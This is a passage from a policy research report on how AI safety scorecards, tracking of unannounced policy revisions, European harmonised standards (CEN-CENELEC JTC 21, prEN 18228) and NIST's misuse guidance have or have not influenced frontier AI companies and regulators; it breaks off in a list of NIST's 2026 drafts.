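SaferAI's assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), is the narrowest of the three main scorecards. It grades twelve companies' safety frameworks and nothing else they published. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is much broader, with 37 indicators on subjects ranging from dangerous capability evaluations to military contracts. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that sixteen companies kept eight promises, which fifteen of them made in 2023 and Apple made in 2024.

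| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Scale | 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100% | Letter grades in six areas | 30 yes/no indicators |
| Evidence | Safety frameworks only | Public documents, news reports, test results and a company survey, to June 2026 | Companies' own publications, to December 2024 |
| Highest | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ | OpenAI, 83% |
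| Lowest | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F | Apple, 13% |
| Overall | Median 18% | Six of nine below C | Mean 53% |

The percentages are not comparable, because SaferAI's standard is deliberately ambitious and adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A more useful figure is the "peer ceiling", the score a framework would get if it matched the best existing one on every criterion. It is 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could also appoint risk officers and internal auditors, as banks do. All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion, a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, so they had no competitor to copy. AEF-1 calls for a similar commitment.

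Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, grade companies for the Future of Life Institute. Each reviewer grades the areas they know and decides how to weight the indicators, and the institute averages the grades. The reviewers are well qualified but not neutral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. That may be true of some indicators, but a company can publish a safety framework whether or not it releases its models' weights.

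SaferAI supplied the indicators for the institute's grades on safety frameworks and shared its evidence, so those grades are not an independent check on SaferAI's own. The two still ranked Meta and Google DeepMind differently. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead, whereas the institute's reviewers gave Meta a C- and Google DeepMind a C. Both companies had revised their frameworks between the two assessments, but part of the difference probably comes from judgement.

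Wang and colleagues tried to limit judgement by turning the White House's own wording into yes/no indicators. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only what a company had published about itself, so a company got no credit for keeping a promise quietly. This matters most for the security of model weights, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. The average score there was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Some high scores also mean little, because companies that made no image or audio models got full marks for watermarking.

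Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report publicly on what they did to meet each commitment, for example after six months. These reports could help show whether the commitments changed anything.

### Changes that companies do not point out

A score applies to one version of a policy, which the company can later change. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs "Watchtower", which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured such changes in *Silent Revision*. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven of the companies.

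Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firm the commitment was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. The next step was to read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and place each material change in one of three groups:

- **Announced:** the account tells readers that the commitment changed, and in which direction.
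- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not how it changed.
- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change at all.

The "silent revision rate" has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, for example, contained 27 material changes. The company announced 14, partly announced 10 and did not announce 3. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 48 per cent (13 of 27) on the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and 11 per cent (3 of 27) on the lenient measure, which does not.

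Partly announced changes can be important. In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed the example of a twofold speed-up from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Readers of the announcement would have known that the thresholds had changed, but not that one had become vaguer.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the company, and together they contained 392 material changes.

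| Type of change | Number | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Commitment strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| Commitment added | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All material changes | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Zhu left the other four revisions, all xAI's, out of these rates because they came with no account of the changes. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall rates to 71 and 43 per cent.

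On the strict reading, companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the lenient reading, there was almost no difference. Companies mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but they were more likely to be vague when they had weakened a commitment.

Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each of these counts as a strengthening, slightly under half of all the changes weakened a policy. Neither figure accounts for importance, although losing a promise to pause matters more than gaining a promise to publish a report.

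The study's main weakness is that Zhu designed the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result, and was the only human coder. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first coding and did the later checks, which is a concern because Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Rechecking the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 per cent, though the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. Two other Claude models then coded a sample. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment, but their agreement about what the company had announced was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

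The sample is also small, since only six companies published accounts, and a single revision can contain dozens of related changes. The gap between 70 and 52 per cent is therefore less certain than an ordinary significance test suggests, although the difference is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu had no comparable figures from other industries, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually high.

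Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for companies to explain how and why a framework changed, and California requires a justification, but a company can satisfy either with general remarks. The strict rate was 60 per cent in the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but there is no sign of improvement yet.

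### What companies did after criticism

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He said more than half of them had answered it, compared with almost no interest at first. Tegmark has a stake in the claim, and no company is publicly known to have confirmed it. Participation has also stopped growing. Fortune reported in December 2025 that five of eight companies had answered, and five of nine answered in 2026. xAI did not respond to the latest survey, although the institute gives credit for answering.

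The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker allows a better test because it named particular companies on a known date. The project checked whether the sixteen original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had kept their promises by the February 2025 deadline. EIN Presswire's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release dated 19 February, announced that most, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, had not fully done so.

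xAI had published a draft framework on 10 February. Zhu found one material change in the next draft, dated 20 February, and it weakened a commitment. The final version in August was weaker in other ways. xAI had committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards, but now said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Meta already had a framework too, and by late March it had replaced the file without changing the version number. The new text no longer covered models that merely matched the current frontier. Mistral still had no framework in the summer of 2026.

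Meta did publish a much fuller version in April 2026, with 57 new commitments. The tracker probably didn't prompt this, because by then more than a year had passed and the EU and California had both introduced rules for such documents.

There is better evidence that research influenced companies' use of changelogs, though the same EU rules complicate it. In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues objected that without changelogs, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment. Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind all published revisions with itemised lists of changes between February and April 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such lists before the objection. The EU's code also calls for a changelog, and Microsoft explained one change in its list as a way "to align with regulatory obligations". The law probably influenced Microsoft, Meta and Google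 DeepMind more than SaferAI's objection did.

Since May 2025, Anthropic has gone further than a changelog by publishing redlines, or marked-up copies, of five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not make two of them clear. The redline did not label those two changes as strengthening or weakening the policy.

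Anthropic started publishing redlines before the work of Zhu or of Stelling and colleagues appeared, so neither can have prompted them. Earlier criticism may have. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the company revised its policy in October 2024. The revision replaced a general commitment to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu could not find this change in the company's account of the revision. But Anthropic is not publicly known to have credited any critic for the redlines, and it may simply have wanted to make small edits easier to follow.

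Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of version 3.0, its largest revision, which dropped the promise to pause. Such a copy might have been hard to read because the rewrite was so thorough, but a full list of changes would have helped. Anthropic explained its main reasons at length but did not identify 27 of the 86 material changes. One of these 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

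A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still came first in the institute's July index, with the same overall grade, C+, as in the previous edition. A company can apparently weaken an important promise and keep its lead in a ranking, especially when its competitors are doing the same. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

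Scorecards may have more effect through campaigners and legislators than through the companies they grade. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of a similar index for internet and telecommunications companies. Drawing on interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information that strengthened their movements. AI scorecards could do the same for campaigners and legislators, but this would take longer and be harder to trace to a particular grade.

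### Better policies and better scores

SaferAI's clearest influence on a company's policy is at G42, whose framework it helped write, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The framework sets up a risk committee of senior managers and promises annual outside audits, and it scored 90 per cent on both criteria. It came third overall, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI influenced the framework through advice rather than a grade, and that advice gave G42 a good idea of what SaferAI would look for.

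G42's promises could still be meaningful. An annual audit would be an improvement if it took place and the auditors had enough access. But Stelling and colleagues point out that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Evidence of a completed audit would be a better indicator of G42's safety than its score.

xAI shows how far a document and a company's conduct can diverge. It scored 75 per cent for its public commitments to disclose risks, yet it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model report, despite having promised to share its test results. Grok 4 also exceeded cybersecurity thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the next month, no longer contained those thresholds, so a grader who read only that version would not have known that xAI had passed them.

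The Future of Life Institute grades some company conduct. Its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, for example, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Much of the evidence about conduct comes from journalists, lawsuits and former employees, so it reveals scandals better than everyday practice. The institute assumes that companies' official reports are truthful. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they disclose too little.

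A grader can give more weight to commitments that could require the company to give something up, which partly guards against policies written to raise a score. In its April 2026 revision, Meta changed its response to a "high" risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and openly listed the change. The same revision contained all those new commitments, so a grader who counted the subjects covered might have raised Meta's score even though its most demanding promise had become easier to keep.

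G42 has written SaferAI's criteria into its policy, which is the second level of adoption. No scorecard or tracker has clearly reached even the first level at a frontier developer, because none of these companies is publicly known to have cited a grade as a reason for changing its framework. Anthropic's redlines are an established procedure, but nothing connects them to a grader. Zhu's proposal dates from September 2026, so it is too early to judge. Public grading may also have stopped some companies from weakening their policies further, but outsiders cannot see cuts that a company planned and then abandoned.

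## European harmonised standards: researchers on the CEN-CENELEC AI committee

SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, also helps write technical standards as an expert at CEN-CENELEC. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021 and is writing the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. A company can ignore a bad grade, but it will have strong legal reasons to follow these standards, so a researcher who changes a clause could have a lasting effect. But the committee works largely in confidence, and outsiders have trouble finding out who proposed what.

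### From the AI Act to a standard

The AI Act leaves much of its detail to standards. For example, it requires the risk that remains in a high-risk AI system to be "acceptable", but does not define the term. Since 1985, EU legislators have set the aims and left standards organisations to work out how to meet them, mostly for the safety of products such as toys and medical devices.

| Stage | What happens |
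|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for standards. For AI it did so in May 2023, and it revised the request in 2025. |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's five working groups write the text and try to reach consensus. |
| Public enquiry | Anyone interested can comment on the draft through the national standards bodies. |
| Formal vote | The national members of CEN and CENELEC vote on the final text. |
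| Assessment | The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. |
| Citation | The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. |

Only the last step gives companies a legal presumption that they comply, known as the presumption of conformity. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) points out that this makes penalties harder to impose but does not completely protect a company from liability.

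In the working groups, experts speak for themselves or their employers. National bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR hold the votes, and each settles its position in a "mirror committee" at home. Researchers can therefore try to influence a standard during drafting and again in a national committee. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups have a right to take part, with EU funding, but cannot vote. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and point out problems but do not write the text.

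These standards mainly cover high-risk systems, such as AI used in education, employment, the courts or critical infrastructure. A frontier developer has to meet the requirements if it sells such a system, for instance a tool for screening job applicants. Customers who build high-risk systems on its models may also ask it for test results. But a separate Code of Practice covers general-purpose models, so even a good standard from JTC 21 would do little about stolen model weights or AI agents acting outside human control inside a company.

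### Who drafts the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, compiled its own in early 2025. The group's *Bias baked in* identifies 143 people.

| Affiliation | Members found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
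| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together had 78 members, or 55 per cent. The group found most of these people by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name, and added others mentioned in members' posts and a few from conference profiles. Several insiders thought the list looked accurate, but the group could not confirm every name, and the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. The group saw no reason to suspect bias in who advertised their membership. That seems optimistic, because consultants have more to gain than civil servants from announcing that they write AI standards, which can win them clients.

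The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list. CEN and CENELEC later defended their openness by pointing to a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, which they said went beyond their usual practice. The European Commission cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, and said it showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

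The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample were counted as "independents", the corporate share would fall from 55 to 38 per cent, and both counts could be right. The Commission did not say how the questionnaire classified consultants or how many experts answered it, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

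Head counts are also a poor measure of influence. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, and one expert recalled that people from seven countries who made very similar points turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position, but a delegation leader can still influence the discussion.

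Few members do much of the writing. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A well-prepared researcher could therefore have more influence than academia's 16 per cent share suggests. Groups outside big technology companies also hold some useful positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

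### Why academics and civil society struggle to take part

Lack of time and money is the most common complaint. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they lacked the time or money for the work. Galvagna had found similar obstacles two years earlier, and also identified the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry as barriers. She interviewed only a few people, partly because secrecy about the committee's membership made it hard to find more.

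Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One person from a non-profit needed nine months just to get access to documents, while some corporate experts had worked on standards for twenty years. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting feedback while participating actively in meetings was a full-time job. These three sets of interviews drew on a small committee and may overlap, but no interviewee seems to have described participation as easy for a small organisation.

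EU funding helps a few groups. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but this has to cover all their standards work, not just AI. Research institutes such as SaferAI are not among the four organisations with guaranteed participation. Galvagna suggested widening that category, giving more grants to individual experts, and setting up a central hub to support civil society. A hub looks especially useful for academics, because an expert on one clause could advise on it without attending years of meetings.

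### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to make the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents public, and to have consultants disclose their clients. It also wanted a better balance of interests on the committee.

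The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the court's rulings.

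The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling did not cover drafts or minutes. It added that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because this would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a good argument for allowing conflicts of interest, but it is a poor argument against disclosing them, since an expert could name an employer or client and stay on the committee.

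By April 2026 Anjinho considered several questions about the Commission's oversight settled, but she still wanted to know whether it could require more openness. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), asked for a meeting about this. She closed the case on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission held the standards bodies accountable and would review their work properly. She still encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency and made several suggestions. The Commission does not have to act on these, and her office has no authority over CEN and CENELEC.

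### The draft standard on risk management

The draft standard closest to the interests of AI safety researchers is prEN 18228, on risk management. By autumn 2024 the committee's chair had published a progress chart that included risk management among several dozen projects. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the committee's drafts for the Act. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

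The public enquiry draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* is dated May 2026, and Slovenia's national edition is dated July. At that stage, the committee still had to address comments, and the text had to pass a vote and get the Commission's approval. Companies that follow the draft get no presumption of conformity.

A provider following the draft identifies how its system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including through foreseeable misuse. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks, evaluates the remaining risks, and collects information after the system is on the market. The provider must set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

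Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It could require that the software wrongly reject qualified women no more than one percentage point more often than qualified men. If tests showed a gap of three points, the company would have to improve the software until it met that criterion. But a competitor could set its limit at four points and sell software with the same three-point gap unchanged. Both companies would have an objective criterion, but the competitor's would allow much more discrimination. A regulator might reject the competitor's limit, but the standard would not specify a number to enforce.

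This approach comes from the equivalent standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, which has nearly the same sentence about criteria and levels, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". The approach makes sense for a standard that covers many kinds of product, since a tolerable error rate for marking homework would be far too high for assigning hospital beds. There is also a democratic argument for it, which is that a private committee that set the acceptable levels would be deciding how much discrimination the law tolerates.

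Leaving out the number leaves much of that decision to the provider, which for most high-risk systems also assesses its own compliance. Frontier safety frameworks have the same weakness. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that outcomes tend to be harder to enforce when standards focus on process. Gornet found that standards organisations were "playing it safe" to avoid hard choices about values. She favours standards for particular uses, where requirements can be more precise.

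The Commission may also object. Its checklist for approving standards calls for reproducible tests and for text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Letting a company choose its own criteria could conflict with the requirement on arbitrary choices, depending on how tightly the final standard controls the choice. The draft has separate clauses on setting and updating the criteria, and an annex on the evidence for them.

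### What the non-industry members wanted

The clearest dispute was over the meaning of risk. ISO treats risk mainly as something an organisation faces in pursuing its objectives. An expert who worked on both its AI committee and JTC 21 warned that this would let companies weigh people's rights against profit. In prEN 18228, risk means the probability and severity of harm, and the draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ISO's general guide to risk management, ISO 31000, appears only in a non-binding annex.

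The critics got the definition they wanted, but they probably did not decide the outcome. The AI Act defines risk in terms of harm, and the Commission had already rejected an ISO management standard for the Act, partly because of that standard's concept of risk. Companies would have gained little by winning the argument in the committee if the Commission then refused to cite the resulting standard. The critics may have sped up the decision, or explained it to engineers who had used ISO's definition for years.

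The draft reflects ETUC's aims less fully. Giorgi doubted that anyone could translate human rights into technical standards. If they tried, she wanted to know what a system must do to avoid discrimination, who gets the data, and who reads the reports. The draft covers fundamental rights throughout and has clauses on test reports and a file of risk records, but its detailed guidance on rights is in another non-binding annex. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, feared that a company could complete every required step and still sell a harmful system. The draft only partly addresses this concern, because the provider must compare the remaining risk with a limit that it sets itself.

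SaferAI's scorecard rewards developers for deciding in advance how much risk they will tolerate, and prEN 18228 requires something similar. This is weak evidence of SaferAI's influence, since the medical standard had the same requirement before SaferAI existed. The draft could slow the uptake of new research. Providers must take account of the "state of the art", but the draft defines this as generally accepted good practice, which need not include research at an experimental stage. A new test for dangerous abilities might not count until companies used it widely.

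### Tracing a clause to its author

CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting must not reveal who else was there or whom they work for, except with consent or where official minutes include the information. One participant from a non-profit thought the rules were so broad that they prevented even a discussion of who was on the committee. Outsiders therefore cannot normally tell whether a useful clause came from Campos, from a Microsoft engineer or from a civil servant.

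The public texts still contain some clues. Many definitions in prEN 18228 cite their source, such as the AI Act, a quality management standard or a software testing standard, so readers can see what the drafters borrowed and changed. The enquiry draft also provides a dated baseline. If a researcher publishes a comment asking for an unusual change and the final standard contains it, the case for influence is much stronger than if the clause was already in the draft. The committee's replies to comments could show whether several countries had asked for the same change.

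Researchers could help by publishing their own proposals. CEN and CENELEC's copyright policy lets contributors keep using their material as long as this does not harm the use of the common work. SaferAI or ETUC could probably release a dated copy of its proposals without revealing what anyone else said.

The evidence so far suggests that non-industry members have helped produce a draft containing some of what they wanted, but a draft does not yet meet the second level of adoption. Even if the definition of risk survives the vote, legislators and the Commission will deserve most of the credit. AI governance researchers have a weaker claim to credit than ETUC and other civil society groups, since nothing distinctive in the text can be traced to them. Campos's place on the committee shows that researchers can join it, but not that they have changed a standard.

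### Whether the Commission should write contested standards

Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, think a committee like JTC 21 is the wrong place to settle conflicts over rights. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* outlines their "twin track" proposal. Standards bodies would continue to write standards that make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would take charge where a provider's interests conflict directly with other people's, or where protecting those people is politically contested. It would use a more open and participatory process to develop "common specifications", which can give companies the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards do.

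Their argument is strongest for choices such as the permissible gap in the recruitment example. Engineers can measure the gap, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how much discrimination a society should accept. But the boundary between the tracks would be hard to draw because many standards contain both technical and political choices. Yeung and Shaw themselves call for more work on the criteria.

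The Commission defends the present system by arguing that standards need technical knowledge from industry and that companies are their main users. It can refuse to cite a bad standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to one that it has cited. Even Giorgi saw some advantage in keeping technical details out of legislation. If the Commission wrote the standards itself, it would need far more staff than it needs to review them, and companies would still lobby. Corporate Europe Observatory, which wants less corporate influence over standards, says that industry lobbied heavily over the AI Act too.

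The better argument for Commission control is therefore that the public could see more of the lobbying and hold someone responsible for the result. Galvagna's earlier proposal would achieve some of this with less disruption by having the Commission use common specifications to address safety and rights concerns that harmonised standards leave out. JTC 21 could then keep its process for managing risk, and the Commission could add limits for the uses where a provider's own choice would be hardest to defend.

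In early 2026 the Commission had no plans to issue common specifications for the Act, but said it would reconsider if the standards proved unsatisfactory. In October it proposed changes to the wider standards system, including clearer deadlines and clearer rules for common specifications. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes these specifications as a back-up for when full standards are not ready. Yeung and Shaw had also cited JTC 21's delays in arguing for common specifications, but they would want the Commission to write the contested ones even if the committee finished on time.

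## NIST, ISO and industry consortia

NIST, the US government's standards agency, is much easier to follow than JTC 21, the European committee. It publishes its drafts and lets anyone comment on them, and many commenters publish their submissions. Outsiders can therefore compare a recommendation with the text before and after NIST received it. ISO and industry consortia leave less of a public record.

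| Body | Who writes the text | How an outside researcher can contribute | What outsiders can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Government staff | Comment on a public draft | Successive drafts and published comments |
| ISO's AI committee, SC 42 | Experts from national standards bodies | Join through a national body | Mostly finished standards |
| Frontier Model Forum | The forum and its member companies | Work with the forum or a member | Finished reports |
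| Appia Foundation | Member organisations | Join, or persuade a member | Finished specifications |

### NIST's framework and the Berkeley profile

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. Under its four "functions", an organisation governs risk by deciding who is responsible for it, maps the ways a system could cause harm, measures those risks, and manages them by deciding which to reduce first. Because the framework has to fit every kind of AI, NIST encourages people to write "profiles" that adapt it to a particular technology or industry.

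A team at UC Berkeley published a profile for general-purpose AI in November 2023 and later updated it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) keeps NIST's structure and adds advice for models that customers can use in ways the developer never planned. For example, where NIST asks an organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, the team asks developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and check them before deciding whether to continue a project. The team also argued in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* (Tech Policy Press) that governments should make such standards mandatory and give regulators the means to enforce them, which NIST cannot do.

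In early 2024 NIST was collecting advice on its assignments under President Biden's executive order on AI. UC Berkeley's *NIST 2023 RFI on AI EO* (2024) offered the profile as a resource for a generative AI companion to NIST's framework, and NIST published such a companion that July. NIST had the Berkeley profile in time to use it, but it is unclear whether it did. The two documents would look alike either way, because both follow NIST's four functions.

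### What happened to the citations

Also in July 2024, NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute published draft guidance on the deliberate misuse of powerful models, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). A second draft with the same title followed six months later (2025). The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Neither draft cites the Berkeley profile in its main text. The first draft does cite another paper led by Barrett, *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often*, to support its advice that developers can start with cheap automated tests and move to expensive ones if the results are worrying or inconclusive. The second draft keeps this advice without a citation, so anyone reading only that draft would miss the connection with Berkeley. Counting citations can therefore understate a researcher's influence. It can also overstate that influence,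 because the first draft cites two other papers at the same point and any of the three could have been NIST's source.

Both drafts also include one of the rules in METR's 2023 proposal, that a developer should adjust or halt development if it cannot adequately protect a dangerous model from theft. NIST may have taken the rule from company policies, several of which it cites elsewhere in the first draft. RAND's influence is easier to see because both drafts cite its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on the attackers a developer should expect, and the second cites it again on stopping thieves from copying large amounts of data.

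### Following GovAI's comments into the second draft

Schuett, Williams and three colleagues at GovAI sent NIST an itemised response to the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The table compares some of their recommendations with the second draft.

| GovAI researchers' recommendation | Second draft |
|---|---|
| Use thresholds based on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and don't let uncertain risk estimates decide deployment | Replaces the practice of setting an unacceptable level of risk with one of matching capabilities to safeguards |
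| Say whether risk estimates should be qualitative or quantitative | Suggests considering both |
| Recommend physical security | Adds it to developers' plans |
| Align the guidance with the Seoul commitments | Suggests aligning transparency reports with them |
| Advise developers to choose responsible providers of computing power | Gives those providers security tasks of their own |
| Recommend safety frameworks | Does not mention them in the main text |
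| Recommend safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use | Does not mention them in the main text |
| Include near misses in reports of incidents and hazards | Narrows the practice to incidents of misuse |

The change to thresholds is the best evidence of influence. The GovAI researchers objected to a specific practice, and NIST replaced it with something close to what they wanted. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already based their frameworks on capabilities, so those companies had reason to ask for the same change. NIST also took only part of the advice. It did not adopt the researchers' definitions of different thresholds, and it still expected developers to consider their tolerance for risk.

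The match on physical security is weaker evidence, because the GovAI researchers had taken the idea from the G7 governments' code of conduct, which NIST could have read itself.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. NIST lists its main changes there but doesn't say who prompted them. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomes several changes that matched its earlier feedback. Both groups may be right, since several commenters could have asked for the same change.

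The second draft seems closer to what advocates of openness would want for models with downloadable weights. The GovAI researchers thought developers should not release the weights of a model more capable than any existing one. NIST instead put more emphasis on "marginal risk", the extra danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, and on making the guidance proportionate for open models.

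The trade association SIIA asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where it could not offer technical guidance. NIST added a note that developers may find some objectives hard to achieve fully with current science, but it did not label individual practices. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) pointed out the need for future guidance on accidents and on models that pursue the wrong goals, but NIST's second draft still leaves out accidental harm.

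Two of NIST's changes weakened outside scrutiny. In the first draft, NIST told developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent" when testing whether attackers could get around a model's safeguards. In the second, it made independence one of several factors to consider. It also dropped advice that developers report on their risk management to independent recipients who could make any failings public. NIST's list of main updates mentions neither change. For researchers who want independent evaluation, these losses may matter more than the gains in the table.

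Published comments can therefore rule out some claims of influence, but they seldom establish one. NIST could make the evidence much stronger by publishing a response to each recommendation, though this would still leave out private contact. GovAI belonged to a consortium that advised the institute, and Schuett was on one of its task forces, so he may have made the same points in a meeting.

The misuse guidance was still a draft in August 2025, according to an update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024). NIST is not publicly known to have issued a final version since.

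### NIST's newer drafts

CAISI has continued to consult the public, taking comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about automated benchmarks that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented its researchers' recent findings on the reliability of AI agents. A *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) from a coalition of civil rights and other civil society groups praised the work and asked CAISI to expand it.

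The draft soon became a reference. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published advice on evaluations that refers readers who want to test AI agents to both the NIST draft and METR's example protocol. METR thus reached an official audience without going through a NIST consultation.

Three more drafts followed in the second half of 2026:

- In August NIST sought comments on a four-stage method for organisations to design their own AI tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).
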